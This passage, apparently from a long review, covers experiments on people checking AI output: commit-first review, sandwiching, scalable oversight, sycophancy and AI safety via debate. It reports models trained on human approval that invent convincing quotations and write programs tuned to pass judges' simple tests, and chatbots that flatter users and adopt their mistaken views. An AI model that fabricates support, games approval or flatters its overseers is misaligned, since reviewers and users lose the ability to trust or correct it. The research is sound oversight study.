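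Some journals already use results-free review, in which referees judge a study's question and methods before they learn what it found. For a registered report, referees do this before the researchers have collected the data, and the editor can agree to publish the study whatever the results. With no results yet, referees can't judge the study more leniently for reaching a conclusion they like.

Referees who don't know the results should treat welcome and unwelcome studies more evenly, but they won't necessarily find more errors. Most of Mahoney's no-results group missed the impossible number, though they had fewer clues to it than the other referees. Withholding results removes hostile referees' extra scrutiny as well as friendly referees' leniency. Referees without the results still read the introduction, which may reveal the expected findings, and their instructions may not include looking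 up its references. A split review of an AI report would assign a particular person to look up the references.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Commit-first review is easier to organise because it needs only one reviewer, who records a judgement and then sees the AI's.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A mock AI suggested replacements and explained them. It identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In some rounds, participants saw the suggestions immediately. In others, they first had to make their own choice, click a button or wait 30 seconds.

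When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, participants who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% across the other three designs. The share who picked the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with those designs, but was 49% among people who had no AI for the same meals. The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment is evidence for making people stop and think, but not for deciding first in particular. Over all the meals, including those the AI got right, the three designs made almost no difference to how often participants picked the right ingredient (57%, against 56%).

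*Who Goes First* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested commit-first review on specialists. Nineteen veterinary radiologists judged which of 33 possible findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other eight gave their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists, so some supposed mistakes are open to dispute. The figures below are the shares of correct answers on the findings that radiologists disagree about least.

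| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answers with the X-ray | 96% | 62% |
| Answered first | 94% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered first were slightly less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. With so few participants, the four-point gap when the AI was wrong could easily be due to chance. Accuracy on all findings was 90% for those who answered first and 91% for the others, and answering first didn't take noticeably longer.

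Those who answered first hardly used the AI. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers and kept about 95% of those that the AI contradicted. The AI alone was right 94% of the time, so they ignored a lot of correct advice. They also found it less useful than the other group did. Some participants complained that the tool interrupted their work, which would make this kind of procedure hard to sustain in a busy clinic.

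### When the AI repeats the reviewer's mistake

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can protect a correct judgement, but all the physicians in Rosenbacke's ear infection study did this, and most of their mistakes were still ones the AI also made.

Fogliato and colleagues' figures show a similar problem. Of the radiologists' 70 changes, 65 were to answers that the AI contradicted and only five were to the more than 9,000 answers that it agreed with. Most of those 9,000 were correct and needed no change, but many were wrong. On the findings in the table, when the AI was wrong, radiologists who answered first were also wrong 34% of the time. Because a finding is either present or absent, they had made the same mistake as the AI. If that rate held for all findings, the eight radiologists shared roughly 200 mistakes with the AI and corrected at most five of them.

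It is less clear that the AI's agreement made them more confident. Rosbach's pathologists, who had also given their own estimates first, were more confident when the AI's estimate was close to their mistaken one. Some of the veterinary radiologists likewise said that the AI had reinforced their confidence. But those who answered first gave the AI a lower score for increasing their confidence (3.0 out of 7, against 4.3 in the other group). They also wanted a colleague's opinion on 3% of the findings that both they and the AI reported, compared with 1% in the other group. This is weak evidence, because the groups were small and some participants never asked for a second opinion. If anything, it suggests that people who commit to an answer first are less reassured by an AI's agreement than people who see its answer straight away.

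A reviewer who takes no reassurance from the AI still needs a reason to check the references. A specialist can follow the commit-first procedure correctly by writing "uniforms improve attendance" and then reading an AI report that agrees, without looking up a single study. In a split review, the source checker has to look up the studies whatever the report concludes and whatever the checker believes about uniforms, and can therefore find that an invented study is missing from the journal.

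A split review gives less protection when the sources are real but mistaken. If most published studies of uniforms share the same flaw, the checker will correctly confirm that they exist and that their findings match the report. The specialist may then accept them for the same reason the AI did. Examiners working blind can also make the same mistake. In the 2025 fingerprint study, different examiners repeated 15% of the wrong exclusions but none of the false matches.

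## Non-specialists checking a model that is usually right

The radiologists and fingerprint examiners in these experiments knew how to do the task themselves. As AI systems improve, more reviewers will face answers they could not have worked out, and eventually there may be no specialist who can tell whether a reviewer judged an answer correctly. Researchers want to know in advance which review methods will still work in that situation.

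Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a way to practise getting reliable work from models that are more capable than their users. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than one group of people but worse than another. The less capable group works with the model without help from the more capable group, who mark the results at the end. The method is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between the two groups'. Cotra's main example was medical advice. GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, had absorbed more about illness than most people know, but tended to write like a random internet user instead of giving the best advice it could. Cotra argues that if a way of getting good advice works for several subjects and for people at several levels of skill, it may keep working after models overtake the specialists too.

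Readers who commented on the proposal were less hopeful. One pointed out that people have faced the same problem for centuries. A business owner who knows no law has to rely on a lawyer to write a contract, and usually ends up with a worse one than an owner who knows the law. Another objection was that the model may produce work that only looks good to the people judging it. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for. Sandwiching can at least reveal it, because the specialists see the work in the end.

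Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simplified version. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chatbot, which they could question however they liked. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on school, university and professional subjects. The rest came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

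| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Specialists, or readers with no time limit (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model at its best and far higher than people working alone. These figures come from only four people per task, though. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth person from each group who scored 84% or 89% without help and so knew too much to count as a non-specialist. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real reviewers seldom do, although their accuracy hardly improved over time.

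The participants became too confident. On MMLU, access to the model raised their average confidence from 54% to 80%, but only 75% of their answers were right. When Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' votes, 84 of the combined answers had the maximum confidence of 99%, and 81% of those were right. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the claims sounded plausible and participants could not look them up.

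### Knowing something the model doesn't

Participants told Bowman and colleagues that cross-examining the model helped. They asked it for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, or asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation between questions. If cross-examination is why they did so well, people might be able to oversee a model that knows much more than they do.

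However, when Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts, they found that participants on MMLU sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. Participants were most accurate when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the gap was wider (3.6 against 5.8). Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise relied on the model.

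The message counts don't prove this, because hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But a rough calculation shows how far such a strategy could have taken them. Suppose that a person knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest from four options. Working alone, this person gets

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4

of them right. The actual figure was 57.2%, which makes *k* about 43%. If the person copies the model's answer to the other 57% of the questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, the total is

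0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 76%

Participants scored 75%. The calculation probably overstates how well the strategy would do, since questions that people get wrong are likely to be harder for a model too. Still, participants could have come close to their score without judging any of the model's arguments.

This is the strongest evidence for the value of expertise. People who already know the answer don't have to be persuaded by the model or detect its mistakes, and specialists know more answers than laypeople do. The same formula roughly shows how much that knowledge helps as models improve, if whether a person knows an answer is unrelated to whether the model gets it right.

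| Model alone | With a layperson who knows 43% of the answers | With a specialist who knows 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 76% | 96% |
| 90% | 94% | 99% |
| 99% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

The specialist adds 39 percentage points to the weakest model and less than one point to the strongest. The table makes this decline look worse than it is in one respect, because the specialist corrects nine in ten of the model's mistakes in every row, and the last few mistakes may matter most.

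A better model's mistakes are also probably harder for the specialist to catch than a weaker model's, but the table assumes they are equally easy. Developers train models on specialists' writing, so as a model improves, it will probably stop making the mistakes that any specialist would notice and keep making those that would fool one. There was some sign of this in the melanoma study, where the AI shared a larger proportion of the best clinicians' mistakes than of the worst clinicians'. A specialist who knows 90% of the answers in a field might know only a few of those that a very good model gets wrong.

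This strategy also doesn't expose fabricated support. Someone using it can skip the model's argument when they know the answer, and otherwise has no independent way to judge it.

The reading task is more encouraging. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between the number of messages and accuracy, and participants who hadn't read the story could hardly have known the answers beforehand. One participant described asking the model for a quotation that contained the answer and then looking for it in the text. Others searched the story for an unusual word from the model's reply. These participants were checking support, which they could do within five minutes because the only source was on their screen.

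### Arguments for both answers

For their own first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that participants would know little about. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly beforehand. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. They estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and then gave their estimates again.

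The non-specialists' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always choosing the answer the model had given beforehand. Offering some of them a bonus made no difference.

The model's original answer was wrong once for each of the 192 participants, and they reached the right answer in 72 of those cases. In 20 of the 72, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants had noticed contradictions in its replies or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, so this kind of questioning exposed roughly one in five of the model's mistakes. Recchia and colleagues warn that it will not work on a model that is wrong but consistent, or on one that hides its mistakes competently.

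Before the conversation, half of the participants read two short arguments written by a language model, one for each answer. The instructions warned them that at least one argument had to contain a fault, such as bad logic or a made-up fact. They also warned that a fault in the argument for one answer doesn't make the other answer right, and participants had to show they understood this.

The researchers measured how far people moved towards the model's answer in log-odds. If *p* is the probability a person gives to that answer,

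log-odds = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The log-odds of a person's confidence are 0 at 50% and rise as the person becomes surer. A move from 90% to 99% is large on this scale, which is useful because the chance of being wrong falls from 10% to 1%. Participants who had not read the arguments moved 1.60 towards the model, enough to take someone from 50% to 83%. Those who had read them moved 1.07, enough to take the same person only to 74%.

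Participants who read both arguments were also more accurate when the model was wrong. But the model was wrong on only one question in four, and the two groups did not differ reliably across all the questions (73% with the arguments and 69% without). Recchia and colleagues also had not planned the analysis of the wrong answers in advance, so it needs repeating. They did not find that the arguments made people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The arguments seem mainly to have made people more cautious about both.

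That caution made participants' final probabilities less accurate. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between a stated probability and the truth, so lower is better. The score was 0.376 for those who had read both arguments and 0.329 for the others. People who confidently follow a model do well on this measure as long as the model is usually right. They would do badly on questions it mostly gets wrong, and a reviewer can't always tell which kind of question they are facing.

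The idea behind the two arguments is much older than language models. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, proposed that people are often biased because they don't think of possibilities that conflict with what they believe. Lord and Lepper had also run the experiment in which Stanford students judged studies of the death penalty. In the 1984 paper, they and Preston studied people weighing new evidence about a social issue and people testing their impression of someone's personality. They either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. Getting people to consider the opposite in these ways corrected the bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

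This fits Edwards and Smith's account, in which people search for objections only when they dislike a conclusion. Telling readers to be fair doesn't make them search, because readers who have found no objections already think they are being fair. Telling them to consider the opposite gives them something to look for.

Specialists can benefit too, at least when the problem is anchoring, in which merely seeing a number influences people's estimates. Requarth mentions German legal professionals whose sentences were influenced by a roll of loaded dice. In an experiment in a real-world setting, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value influenced experts less when they listed arguments against it.

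The errors a reviewer of AI output finds depend largely on which opposite they consider. A specialist who has read that school uniforms improve attendance might ask how that could be false. This could reveal a weakness in the reasoning, such as schools having introduced other rules at the same time, but it gives the specialist no reason to suspect the references. To catch an invented study, the reviewer has to consider the possibility that uniforms do improve attendance but the cited study doesn't exist.

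### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

Participants in that experiment could check the model only against its own output. In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues let people look things up. They hired 106 British freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. GPT-4 answered every question with an argument, and 36 of its answers were right. Participants gave a probability before seeing the AI's answer, another after reading it, and a third after about 20 minutes of online research, during which they were not allowed to use a chatbot.

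Half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4, meant to help them check its answer. The questions didn't help, as participants who received them were right 73% of the time and the others 74%. When the AI had made a mistake, specialists thought only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-specialist towards the right answer. Some participants may have followed the suggestions mechanically when they would have done better to think of their own questions.

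More worryingly, participants in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer after the research than before, even when that answer was wrong. The researchers offered the last 39 participants a $15 bonus for most correct answers, but this didn't prevent the increase in confidence.

Recchia and colleagues also asked participants to explain their reasoning. A common explanation was that they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as a sign that it was right. One participant, who had become surer of a wrong answer, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

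Finding no contradiction is some evidence, but its strength depends on how likely the research was to turn one up. Suppose that the AI is right 75% of the time, that research never casts doubt on a right answer, and that it exposes a wrong one with probability *d*. For someone who has found nothing against the answer, the chance that it is right is

0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × (1 − *d*))

If *d* is 80%, this comes to 94%, and the reader has good reason to feel reassured. If *d* is 20%, it comes to only 79%, so 20 minutes of work should have barely changed the reader's confidence. A layperson looking into a point of evidence law is probably closer to the second case. A specialist has a higher *d*, so an unsuccessful search gives them more reason to feel reassured, provided they actually searched.

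Confidence in wrong answers should not rise on average either. A person who weighs evidence well may sometimes find misleading support for a false claim, but should lose confidence in most false claims after looking into them, because the evidence as a whole favours the truth. Confidence rose, so participants probably gave too much weight to whatever fitted the AI's answer. GPT-4's mistakes may also have happened to be on points where the internet is misleading, since there were only 12 of them and GPT-4 was trained on much the same internet.

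The research was of some use. From start to finish, participants moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but they didn't move away from wrong answers.

Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, although the participants had no stake in contract law or Lojban and mostly began without a firm opinion. They went on to confirm the belief that the AI was probably right. The same person can therefore show automation bias first and confirmation bias later. A layperson accepts an answer because it comes from a machine, and 20 minutes later defends it as their own belief. A specialist who already agrees with the AI starts with confirmation bias.

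Ten other people answered the same questions with web searches and no AI advice. On average they did as well (73%) as the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, but their scores varied far more. The top two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly all of them. Someone who always accepted the AI's answer would score exactly 75%, and most of the 106 scored close to that. The advice may have raised the scores of weak researchers and lowered those of strong ones. That is a guess, because the ten were not randomly chosen from the same pool and nobody knows how the top two would have done with the AI's answers.

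The experiment also sets a harder test for oversight methods than most. In many earlier studies, the AI adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed with it scored only 50%, and almost any method looked good by comparison. In open consultancy, as Recchia and colleagues tested it, the AI argues for the answer it actually favours, so a judge who always agrees with it gets a score that is hard to improve on. They knew of no published test with a frontier model as the adviser in which human judges did better using another method than with open consultancy, although they did not try a full debate between two AI advisers. They caution that the bias may be weaker in specialists, who would find the answers easier to evaluate.

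Hiding the AI's answer may not be enough to prevent the problem because, as Recchia and colleagues point out, reviewers can often guess what a model would say. If a company hires someone to decide whether its model is telling the truth when it claims to be safe, that person already knows the claim and knows that the model is usually right about other things.

### What people's approval trains

A model trained on reviewers' approval may learn to produce more answers of the kind that got past them.

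Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested this on two small models. One model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The researchers trained one version of it to score well with a program that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments, and another to score well with a program that imitated ordinary users' votes between chatbots' answers. The other model wrote computer programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. The researchers used these tests as a stand-in for human approval because they had noticed that people judging such programs mostly try a few simple inputs.

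Afterwards, 35 people had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after the training. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share of correct answers barely changed. The figures below are for questions that the model got wrong both times.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | After training |
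|---|---|---|
| Passages, imitated verdicts on arguments | 41% | 65% |
| Passages, imitated votes between chatbots | 47% | 70% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | 30% | 48% |

The judges put in at least as much effort after the training as before. They used the full three minutes on the passages both times, and after the training they spent slightly longer on the programs and tried more tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the models for correct answers, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often, so the rewards for approval probably caused the problem.

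Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence. Before the training, some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant to the answer, and people noticed. Afterwards it was more convincing. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about open-access journals (which are free to read) with what looked like quotations giving precise sums that such journals would add to national economies. One judge agreed, writing that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". The judge had access to the passage, but three minutes was too little time to read its 5,000 words.

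The programs changed in a similar way. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the judge thought of but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program. The earlier program was also easier to read, and its mistake was easier to find.

These models were tiny by today's standards and the time limits were short, so the effect sizes are mostly of historical interest. Wen and colleagues also didn't compare more and less capable judges. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the judges being laypeople. Training on specialists' approval would reward whatever specialists accept, including a convincing invented reference for a conclusion they already hold.

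The raters' own opinions could make this worse. If raters miss more invented support when they welcome the conclusion, training would favour answers that pair an agreeable conclusion with invented support. Wen and colleagues did not record what their judges believed, so this is a prediction from experiments like Mahoney's.

### Models that agree with their users

There is better evidence that people reward agreement itself. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared 11 leading models with people responding to the same kinds of questions. The models approved of what users had done 49% more often than the people did, even when users described deception or breaking the law.

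Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same work describes a test using 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Other users had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

In one of the experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to take the user's side or not to. People whose chatbot took their side became more certain that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and somewhat less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The results hardly changed after adjusting for participants' personality, background and attitudes to AI. Requarth adds that participants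 often called the agreeable models "objective" or "fair".

A company that trains on ratings like these will reward sycophancy, even if it doesn't mean to. Companies also have a commercial reason to tolerate it, since users come back. The research is limited as evidence about review because it concerns personal conflicts, which often have no correct answer, and the 11 models are no longer the newest. But the chatbot in Bowman and colleagues' experiment behaved much the same way with exam questions. It readily accepted participants' corrections, which helped when they were right, but it also went along with their misunderstandings.

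Sycophancy makes a reviewer and a model agree more often, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence that the answer is right. Suppose a reviewer and a model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the questions, and when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If the model sometimes works out what the reviewer thinks and gives that answer instead of its own, they will agree on more questions but be right less often when they agree.

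| Share of answers in which the model adopts the reviewer's view | They agree | Right when they agree | Both wrong, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 94% | 4% |
| 25% | 76% | 89% | 8% |
| 50% | 84% | 86% | 12% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 20% |

If the model does this half the time, shared mistakes become three times as common. The reviewer cannot see this from the answers and would probably take the frequent agreement as a sign that the model was good. In the last row, consulting the model takes up the reviewer's time without any benefit.

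When a sycophantic model adopts a reviewer's belief, it also has to find or invent an argument for it. If the belief is wrong, there may be few real sources to cite, so this is when the model is most likely to have to invent support.

Specialists may be more exposed to this than laypeople because their prompts tend to reveal more of what they think. A layperson might ask whether school uniforms improve attendance. A researcher who has studied the subject for years is more likely to paste in a draft, as Topaz did, or a list of points to write up, as Hancock did, so the prompt already contains the conclusion.

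Reviewers can reduce the problem by keeping their opinion from the model. They can word questions neutrally, start a new conversation for each one, or have a colleague who doesn't know their view ask it. They can also request the best argument for each side, as in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, so that the prompt doesn't reveal which side they favour. These methods don't remove what the model has learned from earlier raters. If most of the specialists who rated its answers believed that uniforms improve attendance, the model may give that answer to the next specialist without any hint.

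## AI debate before judges with strong beliefs

A reviewer who agrees with an answer has little reason to look for its flaws, but a second AI system rewarded for defeating the first has an incentive to find them. Recchia and colleagues showed people one short argument for each of two answers. In a debate, the advisers also attack each other's arguments before the judge decides.

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training systems that know more than their supervisors by having them debate each other and rewarding the one that persuades a human judge. The judge doesn't have to be able to answer the question. If one system says that a tenant may leave early and the other quotes a clause that forbids it, the judge can read that clause instead of the whole contract. The proposal assumes that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. At the time, Irving and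 colleagues had tried only a basic experiment with images, and it was unknown whether debate would work with human judges.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy, which became the usual comparison for debate. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is right half the time, and replies to the judge's questions. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael describes hiring half of New York University's debate team to argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that someone deciding whether to accept one chatbot's answer is in much the same position as a judge in a consultancy.

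Judges have little reason to prefer one answer over another when the question is about a story they haven't read. Testing whether debate can overcome judges' tendency to favor answers they already agree with requires a subject they have opinions about.

### True and false claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work.

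The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles. Judges who held the mainstream view could still be wrong. Someone who trusts masks, for example, might wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones. In the debate sessions, mainstream judges were right 64% of the time before hearing from the AI, and sceptics were right 62% of the time.

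Judges first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then went through three rounds of either a debate, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, or a consultancy, in which one copy argued for an assigned answer. Afterward, they answered again. The copies could cite sources, but the judges couldn't open them. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies.

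Consultancy also made judges' confidence less accurate. Their Brier score (lower is better) worsened from 0.266 to 0.335, whereas debate improved it from 0.272 to 0.231. A judge who always gave 50% would score 0.25.

The researchers assigned the adviser's side, so some judges had an adviser who agreed with them and others had one who didn't. The table shows the results for each case. The debate figures are derived from the percentages Rahman and colleagues give for each group of judges.

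| Judge's first answer | The AI argued for | Sessions | Judge ended right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The right answer | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | The wrong answer | 140 | 49.3% |
| Right | Both (debate) | 283 | 85% |
| Wrong | The right answer | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | The wrong answer | 90 | 18.9% |
| Wrong | Both (debate) | 165 | 45% |

When judges started with the right answer and the adviser agreed, about one in ten still switched to the wrong answer. When a wrong adviser contradicted them, half gave up the right answer, which is the failure associated with automation bias. When a judge started with the wrong answer, an adviser who was right persuaded them to switch in about three cases out of four.

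The 90 sessions in which the judge and adviser shared a mistake most closely resemble a reviewer approving an error that fits what they already believe. Only 17 ended with the right answer. In the other 73 (81%), the judge kept the mistake, which is close to the melanoma study, where 87% of clinicians kept theirs when the AI agreed with them.

Judges adopted the disagreeing adviser's answer in 133 of 223 sessions (60%). Rahman and colleagues conclude that an adviser who disagrees often provokes resistance, and it did in some sessions, but deference was more common.

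Debate protected judges who began right better than consultancy, in which judges hear from a single adviser, but it was no better at correcting judges who began wrong. About 85% of the judges who began right stayed right with debate, compared with 69% with consultancy. Debate corrected 45% of the judges who began wrong, and consultancy corrected 46% (79 of 173), counting right and wrong advisers together. Debate's rate was more than twice that of consultancy when the adviser shared the judge's mistake, but those judges never heard an argument for the truth, which debate always provided.

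### Debate against an ordinary adviser

The table also gives a rough idea of how debate compares with an adviser who is usually right, as current AI is. Let *q* be the chance that the adviser argues for the right answer, and suppose that 63.2% of judges begin right, as they did in the debates. If judges respond as they did in the experiment, their final accuracy with a single adviser would be

0.632 × [0.896*q* + 0.493(1 − *q*)] + 0.368 × [0.747*q* + 0.189(1 − *q*)] ≈ 0.38 + 0.46*q*

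This reaches debate's 70.1% when *q* is about 70%. An adviser who is right 90% of the time would bring judges to about 79%, so a company that cares only about average accuracy might do better with one good adviser than with debate.

This calculation assumes that the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. If an AI tends to make the same mistakes as the person reviewing it, a single adviser will seldom correct them. Let *s* be the share of a judge's mistakes that the AI also makes. A single adviser then corrects

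0.189*s* + 0.747(1 − *s*)

of the judge's mistakes, which falls below debate's 45% once *s* exceeds about 54%. In the melanoma study, the AI shared half of the best clinicians' mistakes, which is close to the point where debate starts to correct more.

Debate may also work less well when the AI itself is mistaken. GPT-4o argued for wrong answers because the researchers told it to, and it may often have been able to give the right ones. If both copies of a model make the same error, the copy assigned to argue for the truth may not find the fact that would expose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate with AI judges on code and logic. According to later summaries of the paper, debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

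### Mainstream judges, sceptics and the very confident

Debate raised accuracy by about seven percentage points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. After consultancy, mainstream judges' accuracy fell from 63.4% to 55.9%, while sceptics' rose from 59.3% to 64.3%. As a result, mainstream judges were right 15.2 points more often after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was 4.7 points, which was not statistically significant.

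Mainstream judges were easier for a wrong adviser to mislead than sceptics were. Among judges who began with the right answer, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept it when a wrong adviser argued against it, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. When a wrong adviser agreed with a mistaken judge, 4 of 43 mainstream judges corrected themselves, compared with 13 of 47 sceptics. Perhaps people who distrust official advice also distrust an AI. However, a test of whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups was inconclusive (*p* = 0.13).

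Initial confidence may matter more for specialists, who often have firm opinions about their field. The figures below show how often judges corrected a wrong first answer.

| Confidence in the wrong answer | After debate | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Low (up to 40%) | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70%) | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (above 70%) | 33.3% | 41.9% |

None of the differences between debate and consultancy is statistically significant. Still, two thirds of the judges who were strongly confident in a wrong answer kept it after an opponent argued against it for three rounds. If specialists behave the same way, debate will correct them least often when they are most confident in a wrong answer.

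The comparison with consultancy is also flawed in its design. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. Their starting accuracy was only 1.8 points higher, so they don't seem to have known much more about COVID-19, but careful people may benefit more from hearing two sides.

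### AI judges given human beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with copies of GPT-4o, each told to adopt the background and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human participants. After debate, these AI judges were right 78.5% of the time if the debaters had access to the judge's persona and 77.3% if they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, about the same as the human judges.

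AI judges with personas were poor stand-ins for the particular people they imitated. After debate, they gave the same verdict as their human counterparts 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than AI judges without personas (67.9%). Even if their mistakes were unrelated, two judges with accuracies of 77% and 70% would agree about 61% of the time. An organisation therefore can't rely on a model imitating its specialists to predict which mistakes they will miss.

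Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported similar results from a later experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. When they gave AI judges false beliefs, debate made some of the judges less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. People who already held false beliefs about the same topics improved from 20.0% to 44.4%, although there were only 45 of them.

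### Do the results hold up?

Carro and colleagues had 507 people judge statements about ten scientific and technical developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Each person did only one session, so practice couldn't favour debate as it may have in the COVID-19 experiment. Either two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated in three short rounds, or a single copy argued for an assigned answer.

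Accuracy among 92 debate judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among 80 consultancy judges, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose from 57% to 73%. The gain among debate judges overstates the benefit of debate, because they happened to start below the 50% expected from guessing. Their final accuracy was only about nine points higher than the consultancy judges', a difference that could be due to chance in groups this small.

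The number of people who changed their minds in each direction shows the same pattern as in the COVID-19 experiment.

| | COVID-19: debate | COVID-19: one adviser | Technology: debate | Technology: one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began wrong, ended right | 45% | 46% | 35% | 41% |
| Began right, stayed right | 85% | 69% | 89% | 56% |

In both experiments, debate corrected no more of the judges' mistakes than a single adviser assigned to a random side, but it was much better at keeping judges from giving up right answers. Debate is therefore a promising defence against a persuasive AI that contradicts a reviewer who is right. It is less clearly useful for correcting a mistake the reviewer has already made, unless the alternative is an adviser who usually shares that mistake.

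Several judges may do better than one. When Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of groups of three, giving more weight to confident judges, accuracy after debate was 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the case did not improve accuracy, as 63.0% were right before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards. A journal that used debate could therefore collect several referees' verdicts without having them discuss the case.

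A persuasive style can sway judges even when an opponent argues the other side. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in one of four detective stories. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a weakness in human judgement, by making them longer, adding jargon, including logical fallacies or repeatedly returning to an early claim. Judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether it accused the culprit or an innocent suspect.

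That figure may overstate the effect of an ordinary attempt at persuasion, because Liu and colleagues kept only the rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges. But only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side, and they were less likely than the others to choose it (48% against 63%).

Judges were also right more often when the truthful side spoke first (63%) than when it spoke second (41%). The truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. Liu and colleagues treat the difference as an effect of speaking order, but the second pair of stories may have been harder. Showing each debate in both orders, as Carro and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

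### When the claim is true and the source is invented

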